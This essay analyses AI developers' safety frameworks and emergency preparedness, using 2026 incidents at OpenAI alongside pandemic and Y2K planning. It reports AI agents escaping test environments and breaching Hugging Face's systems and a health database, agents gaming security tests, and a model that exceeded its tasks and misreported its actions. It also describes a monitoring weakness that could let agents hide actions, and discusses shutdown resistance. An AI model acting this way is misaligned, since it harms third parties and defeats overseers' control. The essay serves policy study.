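OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous capability. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. At that point OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

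On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this threshold. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

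The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and more defenders would get access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. OpenAI therefore accepted the risk of annoying paying customers.

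The plan shaped much of OpenAI's response. The company had defined Critical sixteen months earlier and had said that staff should start on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI acted while still uncertain, unlike officials in early 2020, who waited for proof.

But OpenAI stopped only part of the work. It continued training on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted its largest paused training run, four days before the Critical designation. Whether this kept the promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it applied only from the designation, OpenAI already had its safeguards in place by then. But the framework calls for extra safeguards on models that are forecast to reach Critical, so a stricter reader could date the obligation to 7 August. The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires a halt only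 until OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model came near Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work, so it had to decide what a Critical standard required while developing the model that needed one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized a related gap when the framework came out, arguing that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

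OpenAI gave its models very hard security tasks that they could try to get around by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The results may both be right, since the tests differed. The framework lets OpenAI decide how much weight to give each.

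### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged it five days later. Astra was not involved.

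OpenAI's framework mostly concerned risks from models already in use, inside or outside the company. This breach happened during testing, which the framework relies on to measure danger. To measure the most a model can do, testers are supposed to use a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, so some of the riskiest work takes place before the safeguards are ready. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools.

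Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. The monitoring tool worked, and the staff seem to have had the authority to stop the test, but they apparently lacked a rule that told them to stop when in doubt.

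OpenAI improvised most of its response. It immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The largest upcoming run stayed on hold longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

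The new rules of 18 August reversed the burden of proof. Under them, the staff on duty on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue. If the monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. The framework provides for outside tests of models and safeguards when OpenAI considers them worthwhile, but its passage on outside participation does not mention investigating accidents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, describe spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their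 conclusions apart from what they note.

The investigators studied the agents, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for what its staff decided and why. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, but they say they covered 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the first warnings. METR has since asked developers to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

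### The new rule in practice

The August rules were tested within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the 30-minute rule, the run would have stopped much sooner if the alert was of the most serious kind and nobody could show it was false.

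Still, the response was much better than in June, when the test continued after an alert and the breach followed about two weeks later. This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The suspension lasted at most eleven days.

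On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI had therefore resumed its most advanced training without outside confirmation that all the known weaknesses had been fixed.

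By November the improvised measures were becoming standing procedure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also said its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, "may" review these decisions, wording that lets the company choose which ones the group sees.

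OpenAI's plan gave even less guidance on warning the people affected. The framework's disclosure passage covers test results and safeguards for major releases, but sets no deadline for telling an organisation that a model has entered its systems. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. One experimental model had accessed an Australian health database (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Without a promised deadline, a government in Australia's position can complain about a late warning but can't show that the developer broke a commitment.

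### The release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model planned for October. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and didn't always report its actions accurately. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint reports that OpenAI had been trying to make its models less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions.

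The framework probably contributed less to this decision than to the handling of the first Astra. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists obedience to instructions among the things that could make a capable model safe, but sets no minimum standard for it. OpenAI applied a standard that outsiders couldn't see beforehand, and the model didn't meet it.

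Holding back a finished product a few weeks before its launch is costly, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests could stop a release. The decision cost OpenAI less because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. It also came three days after OpenAI disclosed the September escape, when releasing a less obedient model would have been hard to defend.

### Did the frameworks bend or help?

If companies weaken their safety frameworks when they become hard to follow, we would expect them to keep the promises that are easy to keep and revise the hard ones. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It built the safeguards it could manage and dropped the pledge that might have forced it to stop while its competitors continued. OpenAI's expected update didn't arrive before the first Critical model, and the company's halt was partial.

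The other reading is that a framework gives staff grounds and procedures for stopping work. The handling of Astra supports this, since an impressive test result led to restrictions within a day because of a definition written in 2025. OpenAI's framework also lets any employee report a suspected violation. But the company's announcements describe its decisions, not the arguments behind them, so we can't tell whether anyone used the framework to overrule a manager who wanted to continue. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. If the company published how often they had done so, outsiders could judge how much influence the group has.

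The most abrupt stops of 2026, in July and September, followed accidents. OpenAI attributed even the August pause to both the breach and the evidence about Astra. If Astra had reached its threshold in a month without incidents, the framework alone might have produced a smaller response. The company also had legal reasons for caution. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the breach, and OpenAI (2026) had explained in May how its safety practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union.

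Overall, the frameworks seem to have helped when a company had decided in advance what to look for and could accept the consequences of responding. They helped much less when the company had left the difficult part for later. This is better than Clarke's fantasy documents, but it is worrying for the crunch period because the frameworks give the least detail on their highest thresholds.

Pausing will also set a company back further by then. In 2026, a company that paused for two weeks lost about two weeks of progress. If AI research ran ten times as fast, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the same pause would lose progress that now takes nearly five months, and a competitor that kept going could gain a decisive lead. OpenAI's framework already allows it to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must acknowledge this publicly,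 remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. It did not invoke this clause in its August and September announcements on Astra.

OpenAI later complained about the same problem that had troubled Anthropic in February. InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI had said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers required to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model passes one. It didn't say who would enforce the limits. They would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect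 improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Shared limits would reduce the competitive pressure, but companies could still dispute whether a model had passed one.

### How much AI labour will go to safety

The largest promise, to direct AI labour towards safety, remains untested. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Cotra said that no developer had committed to a specific share. In 2026 the companies described more such work but did not state a share. Anthropic's public goals include using AI to search its development records for dangerous behaviour, and largely automating attacks on its own safeguards. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. When it moved research into more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment work first.

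OpenAI did poorly on a numerical promise of this kind. In July 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The team responsible disbanded in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

A number would be useful because the work takes a lot of resources even when it goes well. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company has to learn when it can rely on safety work done by AI. Checking everything slows the company down, but stopping too soon may give the AI the power to take over. As an early indication of the resources needed, OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run.

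That figure also shows how a company could meet a target without doing what people expected. Monitoring protects OpenAI's own research, and the company can't train stronger models without it. If monitoring counted towards a promised 20 per cent, the company could meet the target without assigning any AI systems to alignment research or to defences for anyone else. A useful commitment would therefore have to list which work counts and let an outside evaluator check the computing records.

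## How often preparation is aimed at the wrong crisis

Under its framework, OpenAI prepared mostly for accidents with models already in use, but the breach of Hugging Face began in a test. It is hard to say how often preparation is aimed at the wrong crisis, because planners seldom record which crisis they expect, and because a crisis may only partly resemble the expected one. For example, the American influenza plan of 2005 suited the swine flu of 2009 well, but its successor suited Covid-19 only in part.

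### Why planners prepare for the last crisis

Recent disasters are easy to imagine, so people prepare for them. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood, and that the number of policies then fell steadily back to its old level. Communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with those that had also bought more, at about a third of the rate.

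Voters are part of the reason that budgets follow past losses. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Politicians will find it easiest to get money for preparation just after a disaster, when people are thinking about that kind of disaster.

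Experts also organize around known threats. In Britain before 2020, many of the officials and scientists who worked on pandemics met in bodies such as the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling. Their members knew a great deal about influenza, and someone who thought another disease was more dangerous was less likely to be a member.

Basing preparation on past crises is reasonable in itself, because they are the best available evidence of how often each kind occurs. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year because there had been three in the twentieth century.

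### Britain's influenza plan

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In the 2019 risk assessment, officials worked from two scenarios, an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of any other new disease that would kill about 200 and make 2,000 ill. They had modelled the smaller outbreak on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–2003. Both scenarios copied earlier crises, and neither covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. By June 2023 Covid-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK.

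The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. Officials assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, that half the population would fall ill, and that up to 2.5 per cent of those who did would die, which in 2020 would have meant about 837,500 deaths. They planned to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks. Healthy people would carry on as normal, and the government would rely on advice rather than law. Officials also thought the plan would work for other respiratory diseases. Their phrase for this was "ready for flu, ready for anything". When Covid-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home, a measure for which nobody had written guidelines.

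Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that planning to live with the deaths was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for not having it examined. But he has a point, since even the influenza pandemic the planners expected could have killed hundreds of thousands of people with no attempt to stop it. The choice of disease still mattered, because influenza usually passes from one person to the next faster than the Covid virus did in 2020. That leaves less time to find and isolate contacts, so it was more reasonable to be pessimistic about containing influenza than Covid.

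Officials expected either a few cases or an unstoppable wave, so they did not prepare for an outbreak between those extremes. Public health staff could test and trace a few hundred people but could not expand the system quickly. England's new specialist centres for airborne diseases had eight beds. By September 2016 the health department had paused its study of quarantine in East Asia to save staff time. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people stayed at home.

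Officials nearly found the gap in February 2016, when they rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, and agreed that someone should write a briefing paper on it and compare quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department never assigned either task, and neither was complete when Covid-19 arrived. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. It began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. Some participants relied on their memory of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of the plans.

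From 2018 the government gave priority to preparing for leaving the European Union without a deal, and moved staff to that work. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Two former ministers told the inquiry that the Brexit work had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. According to other evidence, it also led to larger stocks of medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. The ministers were defending their own record, but extra staff and knowledge of suppliers would probably help in a different emergency.

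Several government bodies called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, since coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous new diseases between 2002 and 2016. But she accepted that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable risk, and that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully ready. Planners had a sound view of which pandemic was most likely, but they had nothing prepared for the others. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies unit, said the unit didn't have enough staff to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios.

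### What Britain has changed

Hallett made ten recommendations. She wanted risk assessors to consider a range of scenarios instead of a single "reasonable worst case", and ministers to reassess the whole strategy at least every three years. She also called for a national pandemic exercise every three years, with an action plan published within six months, and for outside "red teams" to challenge official advice. Other recommendations covered who should be in charge and included a new independent body to advise on emergencies.

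The UK government (2025) broadly agreed with the first Covid Inquiry report in its January response, but ministers refused to abolish the arrangement under which a single department leads on each emergency, as Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* explains. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, which its *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Early findings showed that decision-making roles were still unclear, particularly for local bodies.

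In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 pandemic strategy with one intended to avoid "just preparing for the pandemic we just had" (UK government, 2026). Planners are to cover five routes of transmission, including insects and contaminated food or water. The health security agency will build large-scale testing and contact tracing services, and ministers will have draft legislation ready for a range of diseases. About £1 billion supports health protection, and most of the work should be finished by 2030.

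Planning now covers a much wider range of transmission routes than before, but the respiratory plan came first. Officials tested a draft of it in Exercise Pegasus and were to adapt it to the other four routes during 2026. This order is sensible if the next pandemic is most likely to be respiratory, though the influenza planners could have made the same argument. An exercise for a disease that spreads another way would be a better sign of change.

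### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan also prepared for the last crisis, with much better results. South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak killed 38 people, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000. Afterwards the country added isolation beds, developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and changed its rules to speed up the approval of new tests in an emergency. It soon found and isolated its first Covid-19 cases in January 2020. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, quickly identified people who might have been exposed, required them to quarantine, and restricted international travel early.

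This worked partly because the crises were alike. MERS, SARS and Covid-19 are all respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses, and health workers can slow all three by finding infected people and isolating them. But the match was imperfect. MERS killed about a third of the people known to have caught it, and SARS, unlike Covid-19, didn't spread widely among people without symptoms.

The preparation was also easy to adapt. A laboratory that can process thousands of samples can switch to a new virus once scientists have developed a test, and contact tracers ask much the same questions whatever the disease. Britain's stockpile of antiviral drugs for influenza did nothing against a coronavirus. Its stockpiled masks and gloves were useful, although Hancock said they were difficult to get out of storage quickly.

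A country can prepare well without having lived through a similar crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) names Singapore, Australia and Germany as better prepared than the UK, with markedly lower death rates in the first six months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. SARS had hit Singapore hard, but Australia and Germany had only a handful of cases. Geography and early border closures explain part of Australia's result.

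We also can't tell from one pandemic which countries judged the risks best. If the 2020 virus had been an influenza as deadly as the one in 1918, it might have overwhelmed contact tracers within weeks, even in South Korea, and Britain's plans for hospitals under extreme pressure would look wiser.

### What researchers expected AI to look like

AI safety researchers had no earlier crisis to learn from, so they reasoned about systems that did not exist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered several routes to machines far cleverer than people, including software copies of human brains. Much of the book concerns a single system that pursues a fixed goal, improves itself and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such a system might behave well while its makers kept it in a sealed environment, then stop behaving well once it was strong enough. In one example,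 a machine whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent grin.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was closer to the technology of the time. Its main example is a cleaning robot that learns by trial and error. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services rather than a single agent.

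Unlike the cleaning robot, language models acquire broad knowledge of human life before they can do much on their own, because companies first train them to predict the next words in huge amounts of text. Anyone can ask such a model whether a robot should break a vase to clean faster and get a sensible answer. Developers can also give it instructions in English instead of defining a goal mathematically.

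Several of the older ideas carried over anyway. Researchers had warned that a system would exploit gaps between the score it received and what its makers wanted, and GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to do so in OpenAI's security tests. Bostrom's worry about keeping an AI in a sealed environment became a practical problem when OpenAI's agents escaped one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by having people choose repeatedly between two short clips of its movements. Companies later used much the same method to train chatbots, with people choosing between answers.

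Other work has had little use so far. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a mathematical goal that would leave an AI willing to be switched off, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. None of their proposals met all their requirements. Developers don't write such goals into language models, so the formal results don't apply to them directly, although people still worry that an AI might resist being switched off.

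People disagree about whether the main fear still holds. Critics say that early writers expected machines to misunderstand human wishes, but language models understand them well. Defenders reply that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to know what people meant but have no reason to care. The cases METR collected of agents defying their users give the defenders some support, since most of those agents could presumably have explained what the users wanted.

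Vague warnings hold up partly because they fit almost any outcome, so their success is a weak reason for researchers to describe only general problems and avoid guessing what the technology will look like. "A system will exploit its score" was true of both game-playing programs and language models, but it didn't help anyone in 2016 decide which safeguards to build. The backflip experiment is better evidence that early work can be useful for later systems, because it produced a method that people could try on the next kind of system.

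### What today's plans take for granted

Many current scenarios for the crunch period have one company in the lead, often with a government deciding how to deal with it. In 2026 there was no clear leader, so a plan that works only with one would have failed. The best evidence of AI speeding up research came from Anthropic, while OpenAI had the first model that it rated Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI also complained that pausing had put it at a disadvantage, which would matter much less to a company far ahead of its rivals. A clear leader could still emerge, as Cotra expects gaps between companies to widen once AI improves itself. A plan that needs several evenly matched companies may therefore fail later.

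The crunch period may start without everyone noticing, which is another possibility that planners commonly overlook. The dispute between Cotra and Anthropic over Anthropic's research threshold is evidence of this. METR needed weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much progress had accelerated, and its estimate is still uncertain. Economists have a similar problem with recessions. The American committee that dates them did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A plan meant to start on the first day of the crunch period may therefore start a year late, so it needs a trigger that people can observe at the time, even if the trigger is sometimes wrong.

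Many safety rules have also treated public release as the dangerous moment, but the July breach and the September escape both happened during testing or training. Release still matters for some dangers, because a criminal can't misuse a model that only its developer can run. That is why OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. A regulator would need powers that apply both before and after release.

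These corrections are risky too, because planners may now prepare for a repeat of the July breach. OpenAI has already built new safeguards against agents breaking out, and Triolo expects a break-in to be the likely trigger for the American-Chinese channel. Such measures are worth having, since agents will probably try to get out again. But they would do little against a model that deliberately did poor safety research, or against executives who used obedient AI to seize power, because neither would need to cross a security boundary.

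### Noticing a wrong scenario early

Planners can check before a crisis whether their preparation matches the risks they expect. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the first AI emergency will be an agent breaking into computer systems, but devotes 90 per cent of its preparation to that case. By its own estimate, most of its work will probably be aimed at the wrong event. This focus may be justified if the case is especially dangerous or especially easy to prepare for, but the ministry should be able to say which reason applies.

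Planners can also write down what would show that an assumption is false. If a plan written in January 2026 had stated that the first serious incident would follow a public release, its owners would have known by late July that they had to revise it. Britain had such a sign on 23 January 2020, when China locked down Wuhan, two months before the British order to stay at home. The former chancellor George Osborne told the inquiry that nobody had thought such a policy possible until then. The lockdown gave officials a reason to reopen an assumption they had left alone since 2011, though it didn't prove that a government could stop the virus.

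Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, suggested to the inquiry that important plans should carry an expiry date. A review every three years may suit pandemics but would be far too slow for AI if research accelerates as Chan and colleagues think possible. A plan might then need review every few months and after every serious incident.

Exercises help if they can reveal a mistake in the scenario. Organisers could begin some exercises at a point before anyone has recognised the emergency, and not tell participants what kind of emergency it is. Red teams could ask what would have to be true for the plan to make things worse. They should include people who disagree with the usual forecasts, because outsiders who have read the same forecasts as the planners will probably share their blind spots.

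The easiest method is to learn from other people's emergencies. After the Hugging Face breach, each AI developer could have written down what would have happened if its own agents had done the same, including who would have seen the first alert and whether they could have stopped the test. Participants in Exercise Alice asked for a similar paper on South Korea four years before Britain needed it. It was never written because nobody was assigned to write it, so a developer that wants such a review should name an author and a deadline.

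## General response capacity or plans for particular AI scenarios

Planners who doubt they can predict the next crisis can prepare for what most crises have in common. Emergency managers call this all-hazards planning. After a flood, an explosion or a bombing, a town has to warn people, shelter them, treat the injured and decide who is in charge, so it can practise these tasks without knowing which disaster will come.

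### How emergency managers combine the two

Official American guidance combines general and specific planning. Under FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a community writes one base plan and attaches annexes to it. FEMA also publishes guides to particular functions, such as evacuation, and to particular hazards and threats. An annex for a function is more specific than the base plan but can still apply to several kinds of emergency. A town can use the same evacuation routes for a hurricane and a chemical spill, though not for an infectious disease.

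The main argument for starting with general response capacity is that people use it often. Staff who run the same command system for every motorway pile-up quickly find out which radios don't work. The command system that served responders well after the Deepwater Horizon spill was a general tool. Staff get no such practice with a plan for a rare event, and a town with ten separate plans may end up with a different person in charge under each one.

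The argument against general guidance is that it is less general than it looks. Domestic Preparedness, a journal for emergency managers, notes that FEMA's earlier guide drew on Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Midwest floods of 1993. FEMA added an annex on terrorism only after the Oklahoma City bombing. British officials made a similar mistake in thinking that being ready for influenza made them ready for anything. An AI emergency might also fit the base plan less well than floods and fires do, since it may have no location and may disable the telephones and records that responders rely on.

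General and specific planning can support each other. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operation Plans*, from ICMA, an association of city and county managers, describes planning as a way to think through a possible crisis and work out which capabilities it would require. A team that plans for one scenario can therefore identify capabilities that are useful in others.

### What the year 2000 preparations left behind

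The preparations for the year 2000 are one example. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Banks and other financial companies spent an estimated $50 billion on the problem, according to Bank Director's *Contingency Planning*, and very little went wrong. Twenty months later, terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center, next to New York's financial district.

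Several people in charge of financial systems then credited the earlier work. *Y2K plans aided in recovery, but more planning needed* (Mearian (2001)) quotes Nasdaq's chief information officer, who was glad to have rehearsed a disaster. Georgia's banking commissioner said that most banks would have been much less prepared without the work (OODA Loop (2003)). The most detailed account is *Challenges to the Payments System Following September 11* (Stewart (2002)), a speech by Jamie Stewart, then the second-ranking official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Stewart explained that before 2000 boards and senior managers had worked out how each core business would operate if its systems failed, and what minimum service it had to provide. They had also improved internal communication and decided to keep lists of telephone numbers for other institutions, regulators and infrastructure providers.

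The claim is well attested, but it rests on judgements made in hindsight, several of them by people who had worked on the preparations. None of these people compared firms that had prepared thoroughly with firms that had not. Some of what worked did not come from those preparations. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, ran without interruption because staff regularly operated it from a backup site and happened to be doing so that morning.

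The plans failed where they had planned for too small a disaster. Standard plans assumed that only one firm would be out of action at a time. On 11 September many firms moved to their backup sites at once, and nobody had tested whether one backup site could connect to another. Employees also struggled to reach the sites. In MIT News' *Y2K readiness helped NYC on 9/11* (2002), the infrastructure researcher Rae Zimmerman gave the year 2000 work much of the credit for the recovery of New York's transport and telecommunications. She also pointed out that Verizon and AT&T had each lost equipment before, but never at the same time.

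People solved the remaining problems with money and contacts. The Federal Reserve supplied tens of billions of dollars to markets, and its daily operations peaked at $81 billion on 14 September. Industry associations held telephone meetings in which, as Stewart put it, people who "knew and trusted each other" made decisions as events unfolded. One association recommended extending the settlement of government bond trades from one day to five, which gave firms time to find errors.

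Preparation for the year 2000 problem was a plan for a particular scenario, but its most useful results in 2001 were general. They came from firms studying their own operations closely, which the scenario had forced them to do. That favours detailed scenario work over vague talk of readiness. But the year 2000 problem had a fixed date, which made it easy to get directors' attention, and an AI crunch period has none. The spending also reflected unusual caution, as the National Academies found that organisations had great difficulty clarifying the risk and became much less willing to tolerate any. Most organisations won't spend on that scale for an AI emergency whose date and form nobody knows. The benefit may also fade with time, since Stewart called it fortunate that the preparations were so recent.

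### Preparations that would help in many AI emergencies

Researchers at RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* programme ask which "no regret" investments would benefit society even if a new AI risk never appeared. CI Fortify, the American government's 2026 guidance to infrastructure operators, is a good candidate. According to Power Magazine, it says operators should be able to disconnect their control systems from outside and business networks and still deliver electricity or water. This would help against a foreign army's hackers, a criminal with an AI model or escaped AI agents. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests better masks, air filtration and routine genetic testing of wastewater to detect new diseases. These would also reduce ordinary respiratory illness, but masks and filters have long lead times.

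Other general preparations would make institutions faster. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use AI in government policy work. Todd wants more people with technical knowledge in government. He also wants money, computing power and access to models to be available at very short notice. This would go further than the small reserve American health officials had in January 2020.

Contacts between agencies are useful in nearly every scenario too. In a national cyber emergency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the civilian response. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the coherence of that response will depend on how well CISA gets agencies working together now. Some soldiers and infrastructure staff have already practised together, defending networks against simulated attacks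 at the Cyber Yankee exercise in Connecticut in May 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Cyber Defense Command drafting plan to defend critical infrastructure* (2026).

General capacity can fail in a particular crisis. A ministry that does its emergency analysis with an AI model would lose the tool if that model were the source of the danger. A fund for buying computing power is of little use if every chip is already taken. Planners can easily miss these weaknesses unless they imagine a specific emergency, so they have to test general capacity against scenarios even if they don't write a plan for each.

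### Stopping a system that has escaped

The most detailed plans are for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists four other recent frameworks, two of them from RAND, and proposes one for events in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They must then remove it before restoring those services, because it may have left dormant copies on other machines.

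Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from an AI that deliberately works against human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against a hostile system he recommends measures that officials authorise and escalate step by step, from isolating a few machines to shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

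The distinction is sensible, but responders would have to know which kind of event they were facing, and the framework leaves out detection and verification. Even after the Hugging Face breach was over, outside investigators spent days studying how the agents had reasoned. Gruetzemacher expects a response to work even if detection is poor. That seems plausible for automatic circuit breakers but much less plausible for a decision to black out a region.

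Some of the necessary tools don't exist. Todd points out that nobody can currently track all the computing power an escaped system might be using, or turn it off quickly, although engineers could design chips that allow this. Developers' internal circuit breakers are further along, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and it had studied the incident while designing the system. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage.

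### The plan for a "black" cyberattack

In November 2026, news outlets reported that the United States had plans for responding to a "black"-level cyberattack. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek financial newspaper that retold Newsweek's story, explains that black is the highest of six levels. The level indicates an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives.

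The official document behind these reports is CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a draft update of the 2016 plan. Public comments on the draft closed in February 2025, and the November 2026 report still relied on it. Under the draft, CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and FBI investigate, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and the organisation under attack keeps its own operations going.

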